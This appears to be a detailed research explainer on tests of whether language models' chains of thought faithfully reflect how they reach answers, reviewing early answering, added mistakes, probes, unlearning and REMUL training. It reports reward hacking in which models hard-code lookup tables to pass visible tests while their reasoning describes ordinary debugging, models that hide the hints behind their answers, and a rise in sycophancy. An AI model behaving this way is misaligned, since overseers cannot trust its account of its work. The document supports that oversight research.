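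A weaker listener can seldom solve the question alone, so a prefix has plenty of room to improve its accuracy. If the listener reaches the original model's answer to a hard question and the prefix doesn't state that answer, the listener probably relied heavily on the prefix. But a weak listener will also fail on many good chains of reasoning.

A stronger listener will often reach a correct answer whatever the prefix contains, and it may repair the speaker's mistakes instead of following them. Its answer matching the speaker's is most informative when the speaker is wrong, because the listener could have avoided the mistake. GPT-OSS-20B's drop from 45% to 24% is an example of a stronger model following a weaker one's mistakes.

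Sivakumaran and colleagues ask for a "similarly capable" listener, which limits both problems. But two models with similar benchmark scores can react very differently to text they didn't write. In another test, Li and Goyal took questions that a model had answered correctly and interrupted its reasoning by inserting the start of its reasoning on an unrelated question. On mathematics questions that all 15 models had reliably solved, Qwen3-1.7B still reached the right answer 98.4% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best benchmark scores of the 15, did so only 33.4% of the time.

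An easily distracted listener might go along with a poor prefix, and the tester could mistake this for clear reasoning by the speaker. The tester can check for this by giving the listener a prefix from a different question and seeing whether it still returns to the question it is supposed to answer.

It is probably best to use several listeners of different strengths and report the lift for each. If a weak and a strong listener both show a large lift, it is unlikely to come from the weak one copying or the strong one solving the problem alone. Averaging their match rates would hide whether both had a large lift.

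### What a failed match can mean

If the listener's answer doesn't match the speaker's, the prefix may be missing the decisive step. That step may come after the cut, or the speaker may never have written it down. Adding the next few lines will often show which. If the listener then reaches the speaker's answer, the prefix was too short, but a step still missing at the end of the chain is a flaw in the chain itself.

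The listener may also be too weak to use a prefix that contains everything it needs, like the one that forgot the purchase of 8 pens. Li and Goyal found a much more serious limit on hard mathematics problems. They gave ten models between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and on the problems that all ten had struggled with, even the best solved only 9.2%. A tester using these models as listeners could easily have blamed the stronger models' reasoning. Running a more capable listener on the same prefix helps to show whether the listener or the reasoning is at fault, provided that the new listener's own no-prefix baseline is low.

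A listener may also fail to follow reasoning because its style is unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues suggest that models rely on their own family's patterns of reasoning, but their results support at most a small effect. Li and Goyal's results don't point to style as the main problem either. Qwen3-1.7B was trained partly on the output of Qwen3-235B, so the larger model's reasoning should have been familiar to it, but it gained no more from that reasoning than from other models' reasoning.

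Smaller features of style can still matter. In the test with unrelated reasoning, the models had the most trouble when the interruption came at the start. Most of them did noticeably better when they kept the first paragraph of their original reasoning, which usually restates the question. A speaker that skips this restatement might get fewer matches from some listeners, even if its reasoning is just as complete.

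Letting the speaker continue from the same prefix helps to separate these causes, because the prefix is in the speaker's own style and the speaker has already produced the answer once. If the speaker usually reaches that answer again and the listener doesn't, the cause may be the listener's ability, the style, or information the speaker has but didn't write down. If the speaker rarely reaches it again either, the listener is probably not the cause. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, repeated only 14% of its wrong answers on FrontierScience-Olympiad when continuing from the first three-quarters of its reasoning, so those answers must often have depended on something in the last quarter or on chance.

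## Giving the shortened reasoning back to the model that wrote it

The first line of the pen chain may have helped a listener reach 29, but the speaker might have answered 29 without writing anything. To find out, a tester has to alter the chain, give it back to the speaker and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and other researchers have since adopted both.

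They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is already settled.

### Early answering

In one test question, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 in its chain of thought and chose the option 7.2%.

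*Early answering* cuts such a chain after each sentence. The model receives the question with none of its chain, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on, and must pick an option immediately each time. The tester counts how often it picks the option it chose after the complete chain. If it picks 7.2% with no chain, the multiplication in the text probably didn't decide the answer.

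The *area over the curve*, or AOC, condenses these counts into one number. Suppose a model gives its final answer 30% of the time with no chain, 40% after a quarter of the chain, 60% after half, 90% after three-quarters and 100% at the end. Joining these points with straight lines gives four strips, each a quarter wide:

```
area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.95) = 0.64
AOC = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36
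```

An AOC of 0 means the model gives its final answer from the start. With these five points, the highest possible score is 0.875, which a model gets if it switches to its final answer only at the very end. A score that high is unlikely on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among five options will match its final answer a fifth of the time.

Different curves can have the same average. Rates of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 give an AOC of 0.35, and so do rates of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. The first model usually reached its final answer without any written reasoning, while the second never did but always reached it with three-quarters of its reasoning. A tester should therefore look at the whole curve, especially its starting point.

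Some later papers calculate the score differently. Sivakumaran and colleagues measure how often the model is *correct* after each cut. If such a score includes questions that the model gets wrong however much of the chain it sees, the chain will look essential on those questions even though it never changed the answer.

### Adding mistakes

In the other test, a second language model rewrites one sentence of the chain of thought to contain a mistake, and the original model continues from there and answers. In the question about the Huhulians, the rewrite changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer had changed, so it wasn't ignoring its chain of thought.

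Lanham and colleagues observe that when the model's result wasn't among the options, it often picked the closest one, and they give this case as an example. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the mistake exactly. Questions with free-form answers avoid this problem.

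They ran both tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 chains per question. The chains were short, at four sentences on average. These are the scores for five of the tasks:

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
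| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right without its chains, so it hardly needed them. More surprisingly, the chains on LogiQA often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on reasoning that doesn't make them more accurate.

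How much the answer depended on the written reasoning also varied with the size of the model. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On sums, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Each score therefore describes one model on one task, and these scores are from 2023.

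An answer can depend on a chain for reasons unrelated to what the chain says. Writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers, and the choice of words could carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Like Wei and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots in place of the chain didn't improve accuracy. They also found that accuracy stayed about the same when a model paraphrased the chains. Neither explanation seems to account for the benefit their model got from its chains.

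### Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful

Lanham and colleagues caution that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful, and that reasoning may be unfaithful without being post-hoc. A model could work out the pen problem internally as 36, 21 and 29, then write down those steps. Cutting the chain short would not change the model's answer, but the full chain would still accurately describe how the model reached it.

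In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found both combinations in newer models. They added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, and kept the cases where the model switched to the option the cue pointed to. They measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each step of its chain of thought.

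On commonsense questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 often grew more confident as its chain went on, even when the chain never acknowledged the cue. In those cases, the chain influenced the answer but left out one of its causes. On graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B was confident in the suggested option from the start and stayed that way, and its chain acknowledged the cue. Early answering would rate the first model as more faithful, although the second gave the better account of its answer.

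They also compared three kinds of model on questions without cues, mostly ones where chains are known to help little. The answer after the chain differed from the answer before it in 65% of cases for models distilled from (trained on the output of) a stronger reasoning model, 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Being a reasoning model therefore doesn't guarantee a high AOC. When these models did change their answers, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned ones to be correcting a mistake.

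### Why an early match seems to count both for and against a chain

Under soft execution, the pen chain counts as more faithful if listeners reach 29 from its first quarter, but under early answering, the speaker answering 29 from the same quarter counts as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues use both measures in one paper, rewarding early matches by listeners and interpreting a low AOC as a sign that the answer was "already inevitable early on in the reasoning chain".

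The tests differ in which model finishes the chain and in whether that model may write out further steps:

| | May continue reasoning | Must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker** | Adding mistakes | Early answering |
| **Another model** | Soft execution | Whole-chain transfer |

In whole-chain transfer, which Pal and colleagues used, the other model receives a finished chain and only has to answer.

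A prefix can do well in both soft execution and early answering if it points clearly to the answer but leaves work to do. For example, a listener given the line "Three boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens" will get 29 if it can write out the subtraction and the addition. A fairly weak speaker that has to answer at once may answer 36 or 21. The listener's match shows that the line was a good start, and the speaker's failure shows that the speaker needed the remaining lines. The two tests are therefore compatible for most chains on hard problems.

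The two measures still conflict when the prefix already states the answer. If the speaker begins with "The answer is 29" and then justifies it, every listener can copy the number, so the match rate can reach 1. The speaker will repeat the number too. If it gave 29 only 30% of the time with no chain but always gives it from the first cut onward, its AOC is 0.09. Early answering is the better guide here because the speaker wrote the steps after the answer.

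A low AOC is less worrying if the speaker works out 29 step by step in the first half of its chain and spends the second half checking it. The answer may have depended on the first half, even though the checking was unnecessary. This case and the more worrying one can produce the same curve, so the tester has to read the part of the chain before the curve levels off to tell them apart.

Only tests on the speaker can show whether a chain was necessary, because necessity depends on what the speaker would have done without it. A listener's lift from the prefix can be large even if the speaker never needed the chain, for example when the speaker has memorized an answer that the listener hasn't. The lift can also be close to zero even if the speaker needed every line, because a stronger listener may solve the question unaided.

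### Finding the answer before the chain begins

In early answering, researchers infer from a model's behavior that its answer was already settled. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.

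They recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the chain of thought. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They used the difference, which is a direction in activation space, as a *probe*. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in that direction. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

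They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and either replaced the chain with an ellipsis or substituted a similar chain that implied the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | Probe AUC | Answer changed, chain removed | Answer changed, wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
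| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote a word, and removing the chain rarely changed it. But a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", so later text can overturn it. A tester who used only one method would conclude either that these models rely heavily on their chains (from adding mistakes) or that they don't need them (from removing the chain).

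The probes did worst on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the model working out the answer during the chain. Yet removing the chain changed at most 20% of the answers on this task. A probe's poor performance is weak evidence that the model needed the chain, because the model could compute the answer just after the point where the probe is applied, or store it in a form that such a simple probe can't detect.

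A probe may predict an answer from something that plays no part in producing it. To check, the researchers added the probe's direction to the model's activations while it wrote. This changed more answers than equally large changes in unrelated directions. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported its new, wrong answer. In another, it correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

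Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have partly affected the answer directly. They also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than steering in unrelated directions. They suggest that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the chain of thought.

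### Making the model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from a chain leaves the model's knowledge intact. If a chain about a pear's density loses the line that gives the number, the model may still produce it from its training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model instead of the text in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

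One method adjusts some of a model's parameters to make one sentence of its reasoning chain less likely. The model then answers the question without writing a chain. If the answer changes for at least one of the sentences, the method counts the chain as faithful. Researchers tested the method on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice datasets. The adjustments left the models' scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, and changed between 0.5% and 5.2% of their answers to other questions.

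Unlearning a step usually changed more answers than adding a mistake to the text. For Llama-3-8B on difficult school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of the chains, while adding a mistake changed it for 16.2%. One exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22.2% and adding a mistake changed 49.7%.

The experiment included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, so none of these chains was necessary in the usual sense. Yet many of them expressed knowledge that the model was using to reach its answer. This is good evidence for Lanham and colleagues' point that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

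According to Tutek and colleagues, an unchanged answer can mean that the unlearning failed, that the model had another valid route to the answer, or that the chain really is unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. But the figures could also be slightly too high, because a chain counts as faithful if the answer changes even once, and a chain with many sentences has more chances to change the answer through general disturbance of the model.

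People were not good at spotting the steps that mattered. Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the drop in the model's confidence after it unlearned that step.

### Measuring sufficiency and necessity separately

Jia and colleagues turn their definitions of sufficiency, completeness and necessity into measurements. For sufficiency, they measure the uncertainty of an outside model that reads the chain without the question. This resembles whole-chain transfer, but it avoids the no-prefix baseline problem because the outside model can't solve a question it hasn't been given.

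They measured necessity in the speaker, in two ways. One way is to stop the answer from drawing on the chain and see how far the speaker's probabilities move:

```
KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )
```

P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. The first term is the speaker's usual distribution over answers, the second is its distribution when it can't use the chain, and D_KL measures the difference between them. The measure is much like early answering with no chain, but it can also detect a loss of confidence that doesn't change the answer.

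The other way uses gradients. For each token t, g_t is how strongly a tiny change to that token's internal representation would affect the answer. The score is the chain's share of the total:

```
Grad-Nec = Σ_(t in C) g_t / Σ_(all t) g_t
```

This takes less compute than deleting or rewriting steps, but the response to tiny changes only approximates the effect of removing a whole step.

To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency and gradient measures. KL-Nec gave the opposite order, and the researchers concluded that it was biased.

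Another possibility is that acknowledging a hint and depending on the chain are separate properties. A model that takes its answer straight from a hint and says so, as QwQ-32B did in the experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, doesn't need its chain, so its KL-Nec should be low. Two models are also too few for a strong validation, since even a random measure has a 50% chance of putting them in the right order.

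### When an unchanged answer is misleading

A model can correct mistakes added to its own reasoning, just as another model can when finishing that reasoning. A model that corrects an added mistake has read its reasoning carefully, but the test will give it the same score as a model that ignored the reasoning.

The size of the problem depends on the model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. In English, one test removed the last third of the chain and another changed a number in its final sentence. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 43 percentage points of accuracy after the cut and 74 after the number was changed, and it often copied the changed number into its answer. Qwen3-32B lost 76 points after the cut but only 22 after the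 number was changed, and it almost never copied the number. Qwen3-32B therefore looks more dependent on its chain than the smaller model when the chain is cut, but less dependent when a number is changed.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had seen the problems in training. But if the models had memorized the answers, they should also have given them when the reasoning was cut short. They may instead have relied on earlier sentences that still contained the right numbers.

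An edit can also disturb a model because the new text looks odd. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced a step with an irrelevant fact from the same general subject, rewritten in the style of the original, and measured how much the log probability of the original answer fell. Drops of less than 0.5 typically meant that the model had ignored or corrected the new sentence, and drops of more than 8 typically meant that the text had become incoherent. Drops in either range therefore reveal little about the replaced step.

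Their results also vary greatly with the kind of edit. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the answer's log-probability fell by an average of 0.58 when the model rewrote everything after the edit, 0.43 when the later steps stayed in place, and 3.47 when the researchers deleted the step and everything after it. A fall of 0.58 makes the answer about 1.8 times less likely, and one of 3.47 about 32 times less likely. Deletion avoids odd replacement text, as Swaroop and colleagues point out, but it also removes more of the chain. A sudden demand for an answer may also be unnatural input for a model that rarely stops reasoning halfway.

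Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to keep their edits natural by accepting a corrupted step only if it was nearly the same length as the original and not much less probable under the model. They then cut off the rest of the chain and measured the percentage change, relative to the full chain, in the model's margin between the correct answer and the next most likely answer.

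The effect was greatest for steps about 70% to 85% of the way through, and later steps added little. This is consistent with the chains finishing the calculation before they end. But each edit corrupted a step and also removed the ones after it, so we can't tell from the score how much each change contributed.

On the logic problems in PrOntoQA, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, and its lead grew by 52.5% after the edits. Ye and colleagues interpret this as post-hoc reasoning. The result does show that the model didn't need an intact chain, but the edits changed its confidence too much for the chain to be irrelevant. The full text seems to have lowered the model's confidence in an answer it could already reach.

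Redundant steps cause a different error. Suppose the pen chain first calculates 36 − 15 + 8 and then checks the result as 36 + 8 − 15. If the speaker uses both calculations, it can still answer 29 when either one is removed, so testing the steps one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The tester would have to remove both together, and a long chain has too many combinations to try them all.

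### Applying the same tests to a program

When Python runs the three-line pen program, the output necessarily depends on the code. If a tester cuts the program off after each line in turn and runs what remains, only the full program gives the correct output, so the AOC is 0.83, the highest possible score for three lines. Adding a mistake is an equally reliable test, because Python never corrects one.

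These results aren't evidence about the model that wrote the program. The hard-coded program `answer = 29` also gets the highest possible AOC for its length, because removing its only line leaves no output. Lanham and colleagues accept that the program in Faithful Chain-of-Thought directly produces the answer and so isn't post-hoc in that respect. But they add that some of the problems they study, including post-hoc reasoning, may still apply to such methods.

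To test the model, the tester has to start before it writes the code. If the model already answers 29 when it has to respond at once, the program may be post-hoc even though Python needs every line. The tester could also use a probe like the one Cox and colleagues used to look for the answer at that point. Another test is to put a mistake in the first line and let the model write the rest. If the model adds a line to undo the mistake, it was probably working from the question or from an answer it already had.

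Many models now reason in English before they write code, and the tester can alter that reasoning too. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests the models could see. The models learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected result for each visible test. They passed nearly all of those tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, their reasoning described normal debugging and almost never included the table.

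Anyone who read the finished program could see where its outputs came from, but the chain gave a false account of how the model had solved the task. Jia and colleagues then changed the training so that only the chain's tokens contributed directly to parameter updates. The models still used lookup tables but wrote them out in their chains much more often.

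## Rewarding a model when listeners can finish its reasoning

Sivakumaran and colleagues designed soft execution for training. The speaker gets a reward for each match, so it should learn over time to write chains that other models can continue. Someone testing a finished chain only has to ask what a match shows, but someone training a model on matches also has to ask which habits produce them.

The researchers trained two speakers, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The three listeners were unmodified copies of these two models and a third model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning.

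### One training step

The first stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. The speaker writes five chains, each with an answer. Three listeners finish each chain from three cuts, so a chain can earn between 0 and 9 matches. GRPO then turns each score r into an *advantage*:

```
advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation
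```

Suppose the five chains earn 9, 7, 7, 4 and 3 matches. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.19.

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 | Chain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Difference from mean | +3 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| Advantage | +1.37 | +0.46 | +0.46 | −0.91 | −1.37 |

The update makes the steps and answers of the first three chains more likely and those of the last two less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It compares each chain only with the others in its group, so the chain with four matches does badly here but would have done well among chains with one or two matches.

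This comparison removes one weakness of the raw match rate, which can be high just because listeners would often reach the speaker's answer from the question alone. That no-prefix baseline adds the same amount to all five scores and to their mean, so the advantages don't change. If a question is so easy that all five chains earn 9, every advantage is zero and the question gives the speaker no training signal.

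But the baseline is the same for the whole group only if all five chains end in the same answer. Suppose three chains for the pen problem end in 29, and two add the 15 pens instead of subtracting them and end in 59. Without a prefix, the listeners answer 29 in six of nine runs and 59 in one. If each chain leads the listeners to its answer in one more run, the scores are 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2. The chains are equally persuasive, yet the first three get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two −1.22. Training therefore makes the speaker more likely to give the answer that listeners would have given anyway. That helps when the listeners are right, as they are here, but when most of them are wrong, it makes the speaker more likely to repeat their mistake.

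In the extreme case, a speaker could ignore the question, always choose the same option and announce it in the first line. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to respond consistently to related inputs. They recommend combining any consistency objective with an ordinary one, such as accuracy on known answers, to prevent trivial solutions of this kind.

### Adding correctness without losing the matches

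Sivakumaran and colleagues first tried a single reward that counted matches and correct answers equally. The match part of the reward rose more slowly than it did when used alone, and the correctness part stagnated. The resulting model was often less accurate than the untrained one, and mentioned hints less often.

The two parts of the reward can cancel out. If one chain in a group is correct but hard to follow, and another is wrong but easy to follow, their total rewards may be about the same. GRPO then doesn't push the model toward one over the other.

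REMUL therefore trains for correctness in a separate second stage. The model learns to predict the correct answer, and a mask excludes the chain from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. This stage doesn't directly teach the model to write different steps, but it may weaken the connection between the steps and the answer. If some training chains lead to a wrong answer, the model learns to give the right answer despite what it has just written. Consistent with this, a version trained only on matches had a higher AOC than full REMUL on all four benchmarks, both for early answering and for adding mistakes.

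### What changed after training

The benchmarks were BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder benchmark related to the training set; ZebraLogicBench, which consists of logic grid puzzles; MuSR, in which the model reads a story and names the most likely murderer; and FOLIO. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 33.3% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, from 32.6% to 35.7% on ZebraLogicBench and from 75.3% to 77.3% on FOLIO. Only the ZebraLogicBench gain is clearly larger than sampling noise. That benchmark has 3,259 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 120 questions and FOLIO has 202, so their standard errors are about 6 and 4 points. Phi-4's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average.

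These are Qwen3-14B's scores on three other measures, before and after REMUL:

| Benchmark | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 0.580 → 0.626 | 0.621 → 0.661 | 91.2 → 92.1 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 0.520 → 0.566 | 0.793 → 0.826 | 93.4 → 95.8 |
| MuSR | 0.332 → 0.325 | 0.708 → 0.722 | 94.9 → 95.5 |
| FOLIO | 0.284 → 0.332 | 0.667 → 0.703 | 93.1 → 92.8 |

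GPT-OSS-20B rated each chain's legibility, or how easy it was to follow, on a scale from 0 to 4, which the researchers appear to have converted to a maximum of 100. The average rose by 0.9 points with REMUL and by 1.5 with training on matches alone, and fell by 2.1 with training on correctness alone. The scores were already above 91 before training, so there was little room for improvement. A language model's legibility rating is also better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

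The AOC scores are better evidence because they come from tests of the speaker that the listeners' reward did not directly target. If each question is scored between 0 and 1 and all questions count, the standard error of a difference on ZebraLogicBench is at most 0.012, so by that standard both gains there are unlikely to be noise. On the three smaller benchmarks, that upper bound is 0.045 to 0.065, so the changes could be noise.

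Training on listener matches alone gave a higher AOC than training on correctness alone, on every benchmark and for both tests. On ZebraLogicBench, early-answering AOC was 0.587 with the match reward and 0.474 with the correctness reward.

REMUL has a smaller advantage over MAT-Steer, a method that adjusts the model's internal activations and needs less compute. MAT-Steer raised early-answering AOC by an average of 0.028, compared with 0.033 for REMUL. On the adding-mistakes test, its average gain was about half of REMUL's.

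Sivakumaran and colleagues describe AOC in terms of the model's accuracy after each cut. They can't have used plain accuracy over all questions, because an AOC of 0.520 on ZebraLogicBench would then mean that shortened chains gave 48% correct answers when complete ones gave only 32.6%. They may have divided by the accuracy with the complete chain. If so, any rise in that accuracy increases the AOC, even if shortened chains give as many correct answers as before. On ZebraLogicBench, the rise from 32.6% to 35.7% would by itself lift the AOC from 0.520 to 0.562, nearly the whole reported gain. The additional correct answers would depend on the later steps, but the model wouldn't depend more on its chain for the answers it already got right.

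### Whether the model mentions a hint

The remaining measure is the hint test, which counts how often a chain acknowledges a planted hint that changed the model's answer. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), used six kinds of hint. According to Young, these include a suggested answer from another person, information in the question's metadata, and details of how an automatic grader will mark the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

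Sivakumaran and colleagues used one kind of hint, in which the user names an answer and adds "I'm curious to hear what you think". They call the score hint usage. Since it covers only questions on which the answer changed, the numbers behind the percentages are small. The counts below follow from the percentages and the number of changed answers that the researchers report for Qwen3-14B:

| Benchmark | Before REMUL | After REMUL | Difference | Standard error |
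|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 35 of 59 (59.3%) | +2.6 points | 9.0 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 839 of 1,247 (67.3%) | 884 of 1,261 (70.1%) | +2.8 points | 1.9 |
| MuSR | 110 of 144 (76.4%) | 116 of 146 (79.5%) | +3.1 points | 4.9 |
| FOLIO | 63 of 100 (63.0%) | 64 of 99 (64.6%) | +1.6 points | 6.8 |
| Together | 1,046 of 1,551 (67.4%) | 1,099 of 1,565 (70.2%) | +2.8 points | 1.7 |

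On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the improvement is one additional chain that mentioned the hint. A difference should be about twice its standard error to be convincing, and none of these differences is that large, even with the four benchmarks combined. But all four differences are in the same direction, and Phi-4 also gained 2.5 points on average, so there may well be a small effect. The standard errors treat the two sets of cases as independent. Many of the same questions probably appear in both, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. However, the standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which adds uncertainty.

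The researchers detected mentions by searching each chain for ten phrases, including "You said", "You think", "I agree" and "Hint". This adds further uncertainty, because a chain that mentions the hint only to reject it counts as using it, while one that attributes its answer to "the user's suggestion" may not count.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much this choice can matter. He applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains in which a hint had changed the answer. For hints that gave someone's opinion, a keyword search found an acknowledgment in 96.8% of chains, while Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found one in only 53.9%. A combination of keywords and other language models found acknowledgments in 883 chains where Claude found none, and Claude found them in 2 chains where the combination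 found none. REMUL's hints are opinions too, so its hint usage probably measures whether a chain mentions the hint much better than whether it admits the hint's influence.

Many of the changes in answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. According to the prompt that Sivakumaran and colleagues printed, the hint named the correct answer. On FOLIO, Qwen3-14B answered about 152 of 202 questions correctly without a hint, so at most 50 answers could have changed from wrong to right, but 100 changed. Either some hints were wrong, or at least half of the changes were to an answer that the hint didn't suggest. A model that samples its text can answer differently on a second attempt, and if that caused those changes, a chain that doesn't mention the hint leaves nothing out.

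In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava criticize the hint test more generally, arguing that it confuses unfaithful chains with incomplete ones. A chain compresses a lot of computation into a short text, so it always omits something. Many of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures, and for some models, more than half were.

### Faithfulness or agreeableness

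Sivakumaran and colleagues point out that hint usage could also rise because a model has become more sycophantic, or more inclined to go along with the user. A model that writes "You're right" more often will score higher on a keyword search even if it is no more open about its reasons. They also measured sycophancy, which rose from 38.6% to 41.8% after REMUL.

They describe the measurement both as a test on mathematics problems in which the user disputes the answer and as the share of answers on the four benchmarks that changed to match the hint. If the second description is right, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so the rise in sycophancy is about as uncertain as the rise in hint usage. Still, the 3.2-point increase in sycophancy is as large as the improvement it might explain. More sycophancy would not be a surprising side effect, because REMUL rewards agreement with other parties.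 Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

Rewarding hint mentions directly had a stronger effect of this kind. Hint usage rose a lot, but accuracy fell by 4.5 points and the model changed its answer on 1,423 ZebraLogicBench questions instead of 1,247. Its AOC for adding mistakes was the lowest of all the versions on every benchmark. So a model can learn to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning. REMUL raised hint usage and both AOC scores on most benchmarks, which sycophancy alone wouldn't explain.

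### Whether the speaker simply states its answer sooner

A speaker could earn nine matches by stating its answer in the first quarter of the chain, and Sivakumaran and colleagues describe no filter to prevent this. That habit would lower the speaker's early-answering AOC, but the AOC rose on three of the four benchmarks and fell by only 0.007 on MuSR. REMUL's main effect was therefore probably not to make the speaker state its answer sooner.

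Shorter chains could also explain the rise in AOC. REMUL shortened chains by 5.9% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 8.0% on FOLIO and 0.8% on ZebraLogicBench, but lengthened them by 2.6% on MuSR. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" became less common on all four benchmarks. If a speaker works out its answer in the same way as before but then second-guesses it less, the answer comes proportionally later in the chain and the AOC goes up.

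If all the missing text came after the speaker had settled on its answer, a rough calculation suggests that the AOC on BIG-Bench Extra Hard would rise from 0.580 to about 0.616, most of the way to the reported 0.626. This effect would account for about half of the gain on FOLIO and hardly any of it on ZebraLogicBench. The score for adding mistakes is less open to this explanation, and it rose on all four benchmarks.

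The listeners' completions also became shorter, by 8% on average when the chains were cut at the halfway point. This could mean that the chains were clearer, or that their first halves contained more of the solution, possibly including the answer. The changes ranged from 27% shorter to 25% longer depending on the listener and benchmark, so the average is not very informative. Counting how many prefixes contain the speaker's answer, before and after training, would check more directly whether the answer appears earlier.

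### Whether the listeners need to be different

Sivakumaran and colleagues repeated the training with two simpler pools of listeners. In one, all three listeners were copies of the speaker run at a higher temperature. In the other, one listener chosen at random from the usual three judged each chain.

| Listeners | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, accuracy | Hint usage | ZebraLogicBench, accuracy | Hint usage |
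|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | 56.7% | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| Three different models | 33.3% | 59.3% | 35.7% | 70.1% |
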